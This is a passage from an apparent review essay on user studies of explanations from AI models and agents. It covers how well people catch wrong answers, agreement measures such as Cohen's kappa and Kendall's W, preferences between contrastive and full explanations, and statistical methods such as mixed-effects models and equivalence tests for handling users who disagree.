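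In one published example, James runs several 60-metre sprints, and the task is to find the earlier sentence that influenced "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might pick the one that repeats the distance from the problem, but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing the repeated distance changed nothing, probably because the model could still read it in the problem, which is another case of a backup cause. A reader who picked that sentence might have been right about what information the model used, and wrong only about the effect of removing one copy of it. The low scores are therefore partly due to a strict definition of influence. Even so, they are a reason not to infer causes from how the text reads.

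### Catching wrong answers

Most recent detection studies test whether people notice that a model's *answer* is wrong, which is easier to score than whether they notice that its explanation is false. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people to check facts that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw only a model's explanation of the answer.

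Overall accuracy was similar, at 86% with the full article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the explanations, but the groups made different mistakes. The published averages imply that the first two groups caught about 74% and 81% of the wrong answers, while the explanation group caught only about 41%. The explanation group made up for this by accepting nearly every right answer. All three groups were about equally confident.

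However, the comparison put the explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes objected to wrong ones anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, so people who believed this had good reason to trust what they read. The result shows what can happen when users mistake advocacy for an independent check. Labelling the explanations honestly might have reduced the effect.

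Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They gave 125 high-school graduates science and maths problems that most could not solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
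| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments for and against help them tell the difference. Their figures do not fully support this. Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, and overall accuracy was the same as with two-sided arguments (60.4%). Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so differences of less than about 14 points could be chance, including the seven-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments are promising but need a larger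 test.

Participants rated the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, as helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer 83% of the time. They rated the model's own reasoning as helpful only 57% of the time. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer in 87% of cases but judged correctly in only 56%, compared with 67% when they found it unhelpful.

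People do better when they can check the work themselves. In Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues' *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 students looked for planted errors in solutions to school maths problems. They judged 73.5% of solutions correctly with ordinary text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram of the steps. But nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 90%. A better measure is how often students found the faulty step, which rose from 66% with text to 85% with the diagram. These readers could redo the sums, but someone judging an explanation of why an engineer moved east has no comparable way to check it.

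### Aids that make checking faster

Making an explanation easier to check can also make users more likely to accept a wrong answer. *HoT* (2025) had models highlight the facts from a question that they used in their answers. Sixty-three students then checked answers with or without the highlights. The highlights cut the average checking time from 62 to 47 seconds and raised accuracy on right answers from 79% to 84%, but lowered accuracy on wrong answers from 72% to 55%.

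The researchers point out that models are usually right, so highlights should still improve accuracy overall. By their figures, this holds only if more than about 75% of the answers are right. Judging highlights by overall accuracy also means treating accepting a wrong answer as no more serious than rejecting a right one, but people usually check answers to find the wrong ones. The gain on right answers is small enough to be chance, while the loss on wrong ones is probably real.

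Outside evidence seems to help users spot false explanations more than a clearer presentation of the model's own argument does. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), web search results helped people detect hallucinations. People also rated the system lower, since they now knew about its mistakes. A developer who chose features by user satisfaction might therefore remove the search results, even though they helped users most.

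Studies of software agents have found similar trade-offs. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found errors in an agent's work faster with a new display of its actions, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been correct. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who said they check agents' work by sampling parts of it and relying on rules of thumb.

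Users may not realise how little they are checking. In preliminary research with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants could describe paying less attention to an AI's work, but did not necessarily notice it at the time. Participants in most detection experiments know that they are looking for errors, and in the 2025 search-and-rescue study their training even included an example of a false reason. An operator busy with another job has no such reminder, so detection rates are probably lower in ordinary use than in these experiments.

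## How much do users disagree about explanation quality, and why?

User studies usually report an average rating or the majority's choice, and both can hide disagreement. Suppose 50 people compare two explanations of an engineer's move. The result is a tie if they all find the explanations equally good, but also if 25 strongly prefer the first and 25 strongly prefer the second. In the second case, a developer who picks either explanation will disappoint half the users.

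### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure of agreement is how often two people give the same answer, but some answers will match by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching answers, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. Suppose two users judge whether each of 100 explanations is helpful:

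| | User B: helpful | User B: unhelpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A: helpful | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| User A: unhelpful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 explanations. But each calls 80% of the explanations helpful, so they would agree on about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% even if their judgements were unrelated. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38. If each had called only half of the explanations helpful and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would have been 0.60.

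A kappa of 1 means two people always agree, 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that. Labels for values between 0 and 1, such as "moderate", are only conventions.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is interpreted the same way, but it works for any number of people and allows missing ratings. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same explanation and D_e is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled. It can also treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

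*Kendall's W* is for rankings. If m people each rank n explanations, we add up the ranks that each explanation receives and calculate S, the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if everyone ranks the items in the same order and 0 if the items' rank totals are all equal. Unlike the other two statistics, it is not corrected for chance, so m people who rank at random get an average W of 1/m, which is 0.33 for three people and 0.03 for 30.

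High agreement does not show that people are right, as the experts' approval of the misleading summary of the random Crafter agent showed.

### The pancake robot and the drone

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents follow programs that specify their goals, the conditions for each option and which options they prefer. Software can read an agent's reasons directly from such a program, so users can disagree about explanations that are all faithful. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compares *full* explanations, which list every factor behind an action, with *contrastive* explanations, which answer "Why did you do this instead of that?" and include only the factors that separate the two options.

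In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation has only two of these factors, which are that it had its own card and that it prefers to use that one.

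Winikoff received 161 responses to an online survey and analysed 104. Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. About a third of them received full explanations, a third received contrastive ones and a third received none. At the end, all of them compared full and contrastive explanations side by side for every scenario.

| Action | Contrastive explanation | Preferred explanation | p |
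|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive | 0.002 |
| 2. Robot mixes by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive | 0.0001 |
| 3. Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full | 0.004 |
| 4. Drone flies to a charging station | It was not at the station, so it could not charge yet | Full | < 0.0001 |
| 5. Drone hands over supplies | It is with the responder and still has the supplies | No significant preference | 0.29 |
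| 6. Drone flies to the depot | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | Split | 0.81 |

In each of the first four scenarios, users clearly leaned toward one explanation, though which one varied by scenario. Users were clearly divided only in scenario 6, where one group preferred the full explanation and another the contrastive one. The statistical test was for a shift away from "no preference", so it could not distinguish this split from general indifference. The split is visible only in the distribution of answers.

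The wording may have contributed to the split. In scenarios 5 and 6, the full explanation mentions a task to guide a first responder, although the drone had agreed to deliver supplies. Readers who noticed this apparent error had a reason to prefer the contrastive version, which doesn't mention the guiding task.

In all six scenarios, participants who saw only one kind of explanation gave similar quality ratings regardless of which kind they saw. The clear preferences appeared only when people saw both. The groups had about 35 people each, which may have been too small to detect moderate differences in the separate ratings. It is also hard to tell what an explanation lacks without seeing the alternative.

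### The alternative the user had in mind

Winikoff suggests that a contrastive explanation helps only if the user had the same alternative in mind. In scenario 3, the software explained why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake in the air. Having a spatula is a good answer to that question, but someone who wondered why the robot was flipping the pancake at all would want to know that the first side was ready, which the explanation left out.

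Scenario 4 seems an even clearer case. The drone had agreed to guide a responder, but its battery was low, so it flew to a charging station. The contrastive explanation explained why it flew there instead of charging immediately. Most people would probably have wondered why it was not guiding the responder, and only the full explanation mentioned the low battery.

Users can disagree about a contrastive explanation because they expected the agent to do different things. Suppose an exploring engineer moves east, away from rubble in the south. One operator expected it to clear the rubble, and another expected it to explore a room in the west. The explanation "I explore every room before clearing rubble" answers the first operator's question but not the second's, which is why the engineer chose the eastern room first.

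Winikoff's suggestion fits the results, but the survey did not ask participants what they had expected. A direct test would ask this first, then compare explanations that address the alternative they expected with explanations that address a different one. Winikoff also recommends letting users name the alternative when they ask the question, which would avoid having to guess it.

### Preference and confidence

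People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who read full ones, with median ratings on a five-point scale of 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation.

In scenarios 3 and 4, full explanations made people less confident that the system had done the right thing than no explanation did (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Yet these were the two scenarios where participants preferred full explanations to contrastive ones. Winikoff suspects that explanations that are too long or complex reduce trust. A full explanation also gives readers more to object to. In scenario 4, for example, it includes the statement that the drone has received no new requests, which is confusing because the drone has just accepted one.

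These two results are less certain than the preferences. The p-values were corrected for comparing three groups, but apparently not for testing six scenarios. Correcting for that too would lower the threshold to 0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.008, and only the four preferences would still be significant.

### Agreement about other explanations

More evidence on how far people agree comes from related tasks. The figures below concern fact-checking and judgements about sentences, not agents.

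Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, asked 12 people to rank explanations of why a language model was unsure whether a claim was true. Each of the 40 claims had three explanations, one from an ordinary prompt and two from versions of a new method that points the model to conflicts and agreements in the evidence. Each person ranked the explanations for ten claims on helpfulness, coverage, consistency, lack of redundancy and overall quality. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes the same study.

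Agreement on overall quality was low across four sets of claims, with Kendall's W between 0.002 and 0.158. It was similarly low for most other criteria, although in one set W reached 0.44 for consistency and 0.49 for coverage. Sun and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of the task and to differences in how people perceived the information.

However, the numbers may not measure disagreement between people. Twelve people ranking ten claims each gives three rankings per claim, and three people ranking at random would have an average W of 0.33. Values this far below that suggest the researchers pooled the 30 rankings in each set. W would then measure whether the same method consistently ranked highest across both people and claims. It would be low even if everyone agreed about each claim, if the best method varied from claim to claim.

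Users may also have disagreed because the explanations were similar in quality. The average ranks for overall quality were 1.97 for the ordinary prompt and 1.91 and 1.93 for the new method's two versions. Sun and colleagues report that people placed the new method first about twice as often as the ordinary prompt, which is the ratio random choices would give, since two of the three explanations came from the new method. For overall quality, the new method came first 67.8% of the time, against 66.7% expected by chance. It did somewhat better on the other criteria, such as helpfulness, where it came first 73% of the time.

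Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, report kappas of 0.31 to 0.41 between four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The experts who checked SySLLM's summaries of agents reached a kappa of 0.72, but they were comparing statements about what an agent did, which depends less on taste.

Whether low agreement matters depends on how researchers use the answers. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), Schuff, Adel and colleagues distinguish annotation from evaluation. Annotators try to find the right label for each item, so their disagreements make the labels unreliable. In an evaluation, researchers want to know how well a whole system serves its users. With suitable statistics, they can compare systems even if individual answers are noisy.

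This defence works best for random differences, whose effect shrinks as researchers average over more people. It doesn't help with two camps like those in scenario 6, because the average describes neither camp. Schuff and colleagues also call explanation quality *intersubjective*, meaning that similar people should respond to an explanation in similar ways. If so, low agreement within a group may mean its members are less alike than the researchers assumed.

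### Careless answers and strict raters

Some disagreement comes from people who are not paying attention. In Winikoff's survey, 30 of the 161 respondents failed at least one of two attention-check questions. If these 30 had answered at random and the others had agreed with an average kappa of 0.60, the average over all pairs would have been about 0.40, because any pair that includes a random respondent has an expected kappa of 0.

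Winikoff removed another 27 people because their answers to a short question about trust did not match their answers to a longer questionnaire. This may have caught more careless respondents, but it may also have removed people who interpreted the two sets of questions differently or changed their minds between them. (Such exclusion rules can affect a study's results.)

Lenient and strict users can agree about which explanation is better and still give different ratings. If one user rates three explanations 5, 4 and 3, and another rates them 3, 2 and 1, both put them in the same order, so Kendall's W is 1. But they never give the same explanation the same rating, so Cohen's kappa is −0.125. Krippendorff's alpha is 0 if it treats the steps on the scale as equal. A low kappa or alpha may therefore mean only that some users are stricter than others. Researchers can check this by comparing the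 order of each user's ratings.

Participants in the fact-checking study ranked explanations, so different uses of a rating scale can't explain their low agreement. But rankings can turn tiny differences in quality into apparent disagreements. Sun and colleagues allowed ties but encouraged participants to avoid them.

### Different readings of the question

Two people can read the same question and judge different things, as the *Frogger* participants did when asked whether a rationale looked human-made. Comments collected by Schuff and colleagues suggest the same problem. In their study, 75 people rated answers from question-answering systems, each explained with sentences from Wikipedia. One participant wrote, "My default answer is incorrect, until the system proves it to be true." Someone who assumes an answer is correct unless the explanation contradicts it would rate the same material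 higher. Another participant could see why the model "thought it" but found nothing useful in the explanation. This person would presumably rate the explanation high for understanding the model and low for usefulness, so a question about overall quality would force them to choose between the two.

More precise questions should reduce this kind of disagreement. If people still disagree when they are clearly judging the same thing, the cause is more likely to be differences in what they know, expect or need.

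### What people with an AI background see

In a later study by some of the *Frogger* researchers, people with different backgrounds preferred different explanations. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students taking a university course on AI with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The two groups had similar ages and levels of education.

Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded astronauts. The robots moved identically, succeeding and failing in the same ways, but accompanied their moves with different output:

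- The *rationale* robot gave reasons in natural language.
- The *action* robot only stated its move, as in "I will move right".
- The *number* robot displayed the values that its program assigned to the possible moves, without labels.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities: how understandable, intelligent and friendly they were, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance. Overall, both the students and the people without an AI background ranked the rationale robot highest. Compared with the students, people without an AI background had about twice the odds of giving the action robot a higher rank, and about half the odds of giving the number robot a higher rank.

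Part of the reason is that the groups wanted different things from an explanation, and each valued the robot that seemed to provide them. In their written comments, many students thought the numbers would let them diagnose a fault, and one wrote, "As an engineer, I want to fix things." People without an AI background did not find the numbers useful, but liked being able to check that the action robot did what it had announced.

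However, the students' expertise did not make them better judges. The numbers had no labels, so nobody could tell from the display which move each number belonged to. A few students correctly guessed what the numbers were, but even labelled numbers would have shown only which move the program favoured, not why. The students ranked the number robot as less understandable than the action robot. They still ranked it as more intelligent, apparently because the numbers made them think of an algorithm, even though all three robots used the same one.

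Some people without an AI background also thought the number robot's output was a sign of intelligence, but for a different reason. One "deemed it to be intelligent" precisely because its output was incomprehensible. The groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the robot's intelligence (p = 0.18), so people can give similar rankings for quite different reasons.

The rationales, which users preferred, were not the most faithful explanations either. A translation network wrote them to sound plausible, while the numbers were the values that determined the agent's moves. If a study judged explanations by user preference, both groups would choose the rationales.

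The study can't show that AI knowledge alone caused the differences. The students all attended one university, while the others were paid online workers, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they enjoy technical puzzles.

### Expectations, needs and demographics

The same person may also want different explanations at different times. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) describes an experiment in which factual explanations suited people when an AI's output matched their expectations. When it did not, neither factual nor counterfactual explanations seemed suitable. Two users with the same background could therefore disagree because the output surprised only one of them. Winikoff makes a similar point about the alternative in the user's mind.

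What users need from an explanation depends on their task. In an example from Schuff and colleagues, a coloured map of the words that influenced a model may be enough for a developer but too much work for someone who only uses the system. Similarly, an operator may want one sentence before the next move, while the person who has to repair the policy may want all the tests on the decision path, so each could reasonably give a low rating to the explanation the other prefers.

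The evidence for broad demographic differences is weaker. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites earlier work in which gender and education affected the explanations people preferred, but says understanding of such links is limited. Winikoff found a few differences; for example, women reported understanding the system better than men did in scenario 2, but not in the other five. With so many comparisons, one or two such differences could easily arise by chance.

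### Are the differences stable?

If people differ in stable ways, those differences should recur across each person's answers. Chen and colleagues tested this using the four people who had judged pairs of sentences and explained each judgement in writing. The researchers trained a program to identify who had given an answer, using half of the sentence pairs for training and half for testing. They converted each judgement and its explanation into a vector, then removed the part that reflected the sentences themselves so that the program had to rely on the person's habits.

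The program identified the right person 57.3% of the time from a single answer, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 answers. So a person's habits are hard to see in one answer, because the content obscures them, but become clear over many.

Some of these habits concerned the judgements, with one person choosing "neutral" more often than the others and another choosing "contradiction" more often. Others were habits of writing, such as using longer explanations or more words like "might", which could identify someone whose judgements matched everyone else's. The result also comes from only four people in each of two tasks, who wrote explanations rather than rating them. It shows that individual differences can be stable, but not that users have stable preferences about explanations of agents.

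The differences were regular enough for language models to learn. Small models trained on one person's earlier answers imitated that person better than models given only examples in the prompt. Training them to prefer that person's answer over another person's valid answer about the same sentences further improved the imitation.

Studies of agents rarely collect enough answers from each user to distinguish lasting preferences from reactions to particular scenarios. Winikoff's participants, for example, each compared only six pairs of explanations. Researchers could ask the same people to compare explanations of dozens of actions and repeat some comparisons a few weeks later. If the same people kept choosing the shorter explanation, a developer would have good reason to offer both lengths.

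## What can a study conclude when its users disagree?

Suppose 100 people compare two explanations on a scale where 1 is a strong preference for explanation A, 3 is no preference, and 5 is a strong preference for explanation B. The average is 3 both in a *divided* survey, where 50 people answer 1 and 50 answer 5, and in an *indifferent* survey, where all 100 answer 3.

Researchers usually test whether the average differs from 3. For the divided survey, a t-test gives a difference of zero (p = 1), with a 95% interval for the average of 2.6 to 3.4. For the indifferent survey, the t-test gives no result because the answers do not vary. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common alternative, discards answers of 3, so it has no data left. For either survey, a paper would probably report "no significant difference", as happened with the scenario that split Winikoff's participants. That describes the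 indifferent survey well enough, but everyone in the divided survey saw a large difference.

The distribution of answers would show that users split into two groups, but not whether their preferences are firm. To find that out, researchers have to ask each person several times and use statistical methods that account for repeated answers from the same person.

### What repeated answers are worth

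Twenty answers from one person contain less information about users in general than one answer from each of 20 people. The *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per person, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

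Zhang and colleagues collected 1,106 answers from 40 people in their 2023 search-and-rescue study, or about 28 each. They did not report ρ, the correlation between answers from the same person, but even a low value of 0.1 would give a design effect of 1 + 26.65 × 0.1 ≈ 3.7. The answers would then carry as much information as about 300 independent ones, and the correct standard error would be almost twice the one that assumes independence. If each person had always preferred the same type of explanation, ρ would be 1 and the answers would carry only as much information as 40 independent ones. Extra answers from the same user therefore add less when users disagree with each other more consistently.

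The researchers used a binomial test, which assumes that every answer is independent. But each of their three comparisons had about 370 answers, roughly nine per person. If the correlation between one person's answers were ρ = 0.1, those 370 would carry about as much information as 200 independent answers. A 55–45 split, which would be significant with 370 independent answers (one-sided p of about 0.03), would then have a p-value of about 0.08.

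The chi-squared test, the ordinary t-test and the Mann–Whitney test all assume that answers are independent, so they can mislead when researchers pool several answers from each person. A simple remedy is to average each person's answers and test the averages. Researchers can also compare explanations within each person, as *XSPLAIN* (2026) did in a study where 51 people each rated three methods. Readers can check for the problem only if a paper reports how many answers each person gave. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measures of agreement, notes that methodological guidance recommends describing this part of a study's design.

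Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters by resampling real ratings to simulate comparisons between a model and a slightly worse version of it. In one dataset, 123 people had each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored who gave each rating, and 0.045 when it kept each person's ratings together. In a dataset of social-media comments, accounting for the raters increased the ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures. A study that ignores repeated answers from the same person is therefore more likely to report a difference that another team can't reproduce.

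### Separating users from scenarios

Averaging each person's answers gives a valid test but discards information about the scenarios. A *mixed-effects model* keeps it. Suppose every user rates explanations A and B in every scenario. User i's rating in scenario j is

y = α + u_i + s_j + (β + b_i + c_j)x + ε

where x is 1 for explanation A and 0 for explanation B. The terms are:

- α, the average rating of explanation B
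- β, the average effect, or how much higher people rate A than B overall
- u_i, the user's leniency, which raises or lowers all of that user's ratings
- b_i, the user's own effect, or how far that user's preference for A differs from the average
- s_j, how highly people rate both explanations in that scenario
- c_j, the scenario's own effect on the preference for A
- ε, whatever is left over, such as a moment's inattention

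Suppose α is 3.2 and β is 0.3. In a typical scenario, a lenient user with u = 0.5 and b = −0.8 would rate B at 3.2 + 0.5 = 3.7 and A at 3.7 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 3.2. B serves this user better, although A is better on average.

The model also estimates how widely b_i varies between users. If b_i follows a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation σ_b, the share of users better served by A is Φ(β/σ_b), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With an average effect of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.0, this is Φ(0.3), or about 62%, and the other 38% are better served by B. Recruiting more users would make the estimate of 0.3 more precise but would not reduce the 38%. About 21% of users would prefer B by at least half a point, which might be reason enough to keep it available.

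A normal distribution describes two opposed groups of users poorly. If fitted to the divided survey, it would correctly put half the users on each side, but it would also imply that about a fifth were within half a point of indifference, when none were. Researchers should therefore plot each user's individual effect as well as report the spread.

Many studies include only part of this model. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) gives each participant and each item its own starting level, equivalent to u_i and s_j. Statisticians call these *random intercepts*, and b_i and c_j *random slopes*. Random intercepts account for lenient users and easy items, but a model without random slopes assumes that an explanation helps everyone equally.

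### Who gained, and who lost

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explained the predictions of seven models, such as a patient's risk of dying or a fault in a circuit board. Everyone saw each chart once on its own and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model. The explanations raised the average rating by 0.35 points.

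The planned model included only random intercepts and gave a standard error of 0.041. Allowing the effect to differ between people raised the standard error by about 60%, to 0.066. The average gain was still clearly above zero, but gains varied a lot between participants. Ratings rose for 55.5% of them, stayed the same for 18.8% and fell for 25.8%.

Reporting such percentages is good practice, and *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results*, a paper on education research, recommends it. But each person's change includes noise, so a few of those whose ratings fell may have benefited. The mixed-effects model is meant to remove this noise. With the spread of 0.49 that Truss and colleagues report, the underlying effect would be positive for about 76% of people.

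The reported spread is probably too low. The individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.75, and the published standard errors imply that noise accounts for only about a third of their variance. Removing that noise leaves a spread of about 0.6, which implies that about 72% of users felt they understood more with the explanation. With either spread, roughly a quarter of users seem to have felt they understood less.

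The gains were largest for people who gave low ratings without an explanation. These people may have needed the most help, but the scale may also partly explain the difference, because someone who already answers 5 can't go higher.

### Why scenarios need sampling too

Researchers usually want their conclusions about explanations to hold beyond the few scenarios they chose. If the preference for A varies between scenarios, a different choice of scenarios would have given a different average. Winikoff's results are an extreme case, because a survey with only the first two scenarios would have shown a preference for contrastive explanations, and one with only the next two would have shown a preference for full ones.

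If each user rates both explanations once in every scenario, the squared standard error of the average effect is approximately

σ_b²/N + σ_c²/K + 2σ²/(NK)

where N is the number of users, K is the number of scenarios, and σ_b, σ_c and σ are the standard deviations of b_i, c_j and ε. Suppose these are 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0. With 100 users and six scenarios, the standard error is 0.23. Doubling the number of users lowers it only to 0.22, while doubling the number of scenarios lowers it to 0.18. Even with an unlimited number of users, six scenarios would leave a standard error of 0.20, so an average effect of 0.3 could not be told apart from zero.

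Pandita and colleagues recommend more ratings per item, and several of their measures needed the fewest ratings in total when 100 people rated only ten items. That advice may not apply to explanations. In their simulations, the worse model's errors were spread randomly over all its responses, so no item systematically favoured it. Ten scenarios are a small sample when users' preferences can reverse from one scenario to the next.

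Truss and colleagues treated their seven scenarios as the only ones of interest, so their standard errors do not cover new scenarios. The average rating of understanding rose in all seven, by 0.19 to 0.53 points, so it would probably rise for similar charts too. It's harder to say what would happen with explanations of a robot's actions.

### Four conclusions that need different evidence

In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice, Patra and Jha (2026) argue that a result supports a claim only if the claim matches both the method and how researchers ran the study. When users disagree about explanations, at least four claims are worth separating.

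| Claim | Evidence it needs | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A is better on average | An interval for β that lies above zero and allows for repeated answers and different scenarios | A test on pooled answers |
| A is better for most users | An interval for the share of users better served by A that lies above 50% | A higher average |
| A is better for an identified group | A difference in effect between groups that the researchers named in advance, or a second study | A significant result in one group but not in another |
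| A and B are equally good | An average difference within a margin set in advance, and little variation between users | A non-significant difference |

An explanation can have a higher average rating than another even when most users prefer the other one. If 30 users rate explanation A two points higher than B and the other 70 rate it half a point lower, A's average is 0.25 points higher. Whether to choose A depends on what the ratings represent. If the 30 users can't follow B at all and the other 70 only find A a little long, A may well be the better choice.

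To support a claim about most users, a study needs enough users and enough answers from each. If 62 of 100 users are better served by explanation A, the 95% interval for the share is about 52% to 71%, which only just supports the claim. That calculation assumes the researchers know for certain which explanation serves each user better, and they can't know this from one or two ratings.

### Showing that two explanations are equally good

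A non-significant difference is not good evidence that two explanations are equally good, as the comparison with an expert's explanations in search and rescue showed. An *equivalence test* can provide that evidence by checking whether the data rule out differences larger than a chosen margin in either direction. At the usual 5% level, they do if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

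*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares a small model with GPT-4o mini on the quality of sound adjustments, which listeners rated on a five-point scale. The equivalence margin was 0.25 points either way. The average difference was 0.115 with a standard error of 0.069, so the 90% interval was 0.115 ± 1.645 × 0.069, or 0.002 to 0.229. This lies within the margin, so the two models count as equivalent. The interval also excludes zero, which suggests a real difference, but one too small to matter by this standard.

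This conclusion depends on an accurate standard error. If the true standard error were a fifth higher, the interval would extend beyond 0.25. A design effect of 1.44 would raise it that much, and ten answers per person, with a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same person, would be enough to produce that design effect.

Researchers must also choose the margin before they see the data, since any two explanations count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin that each of its results would have satisfied, but presents these figures as limits on how large the effects could be, not as proof of equivalence. This is reasonable when nobody set a margin in advance.

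Even a well-run equivalence test measures only the average preference. If 1,000 people took the divided survey and split 500 to 500, the 90% interval would extend about 0.1 points either side of no preference. With a margin of 0.25 points, the two explanations would count as equivalent, although every user strongly preferred one or the other. To claim that explanations are interchangeable, a study therefore also needs to estimate how many users have a preference large enough to matter.

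### Groups found after the fact

Sometimes a study can show which explanation suits which users. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared ways to present an agent's policy. Participants overall predicted the agent's behaviour more accurately from a decision tree, but those with little computer-science experience did better with a modified text version. A designer who relied on the overall result would have given these users a format that worked less well for them.

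Such findings are less reliable when researchers search for them after the study. Patra and Jha put the chance of at least one significant result at about 64% when researchers run 20 independent tests and there is no real effect. They add that effects selected this way tend to look larger than they are, even after a correction for multiple tests.

Truss and colleagues tested whether the effects of explanations differed by education, everyday use of AI, and use of tools that explain AI models. They corrected for multiple tests and called these analyses exploratory. After correction, explanations raised trust significantly more in people with more education and in people who used AI more often. Explanations also raised both trust and understanding significantly more in people who seldom used explanation tools.

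However, the researchers tested these differences with the model that assumes the same effect for everyone in a group. If the standard errors should be about 60% larger here as well, the p-value for education would rise from 0.014 to about 0.13, and the one for everyday AI use from 0.002 to about 0.05. Only the finding about explanation tools would remain clearly significant. Frequent users of those tools also rated their understanding higher overall, so they had less room to improve. A new study that names this group in advance could fairly test whether the difference is real.

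### Removing people who disagree

Exclusion rules are meant to remove careless answers, but they can also change which explanation users appear to prefer. Suppose 400 users split evenly between explanations A and B, and a rule removes 10% of those who prefer A and 30% of those who prefer B. That leaves 180 users who prefer A and 140 who prefer B, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.03) created by the exclusions.

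When users disagree, excluding people whose ratings are far from everyone else's could easily remove the smaller camp, because its members would look like outliers. Excluding people for inconsistent answers is risky too. Winikoff removed people whose two trust scores didn't match, but most participants gave those scores after reading explanations. If one kind of explanation made trust more changeable, the rule would have removed more of the people who read it, leaving the groups less comparable.

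Attention checks are safer because they usually have nothing to do with the explanations, but the checks themselves can be faulty. In Truss and colleagues' study, 53 of the 128 participants (41%) failed at least one of three checks. Most failures came from one question, which asked whether 2010 came after 1990. Of the 41 people who got it wrong, 27 passed both other checks, and the researchers could not rule out an error in the answer key. By comparison, *Explanation Navigator* (2026), another online study of explanations, excluded only 4 of its 320 participants for failing attention checks.

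Truss and colleagues committed in advance to keeping everyone in the main analysis and repeating it without those who failed. The average gain in understanding was 0.35 points with everyone included and 0.38 without those who failed, so excluding them made little difference. If the results had differed more, readers would have needed to see both.

### Rescaling the ratings

Researchers can also reduce disagreement by adjusting the ratings. They can subtract each user's average from that user's ratings, which removes differences in leniency. They sometimes also divide by the user's standard deviation, so that everyone's ratings are equally spread out. This step removes real information, because a user who sees only a slight difference between two explanations then counts as much as one who sees a large difference.

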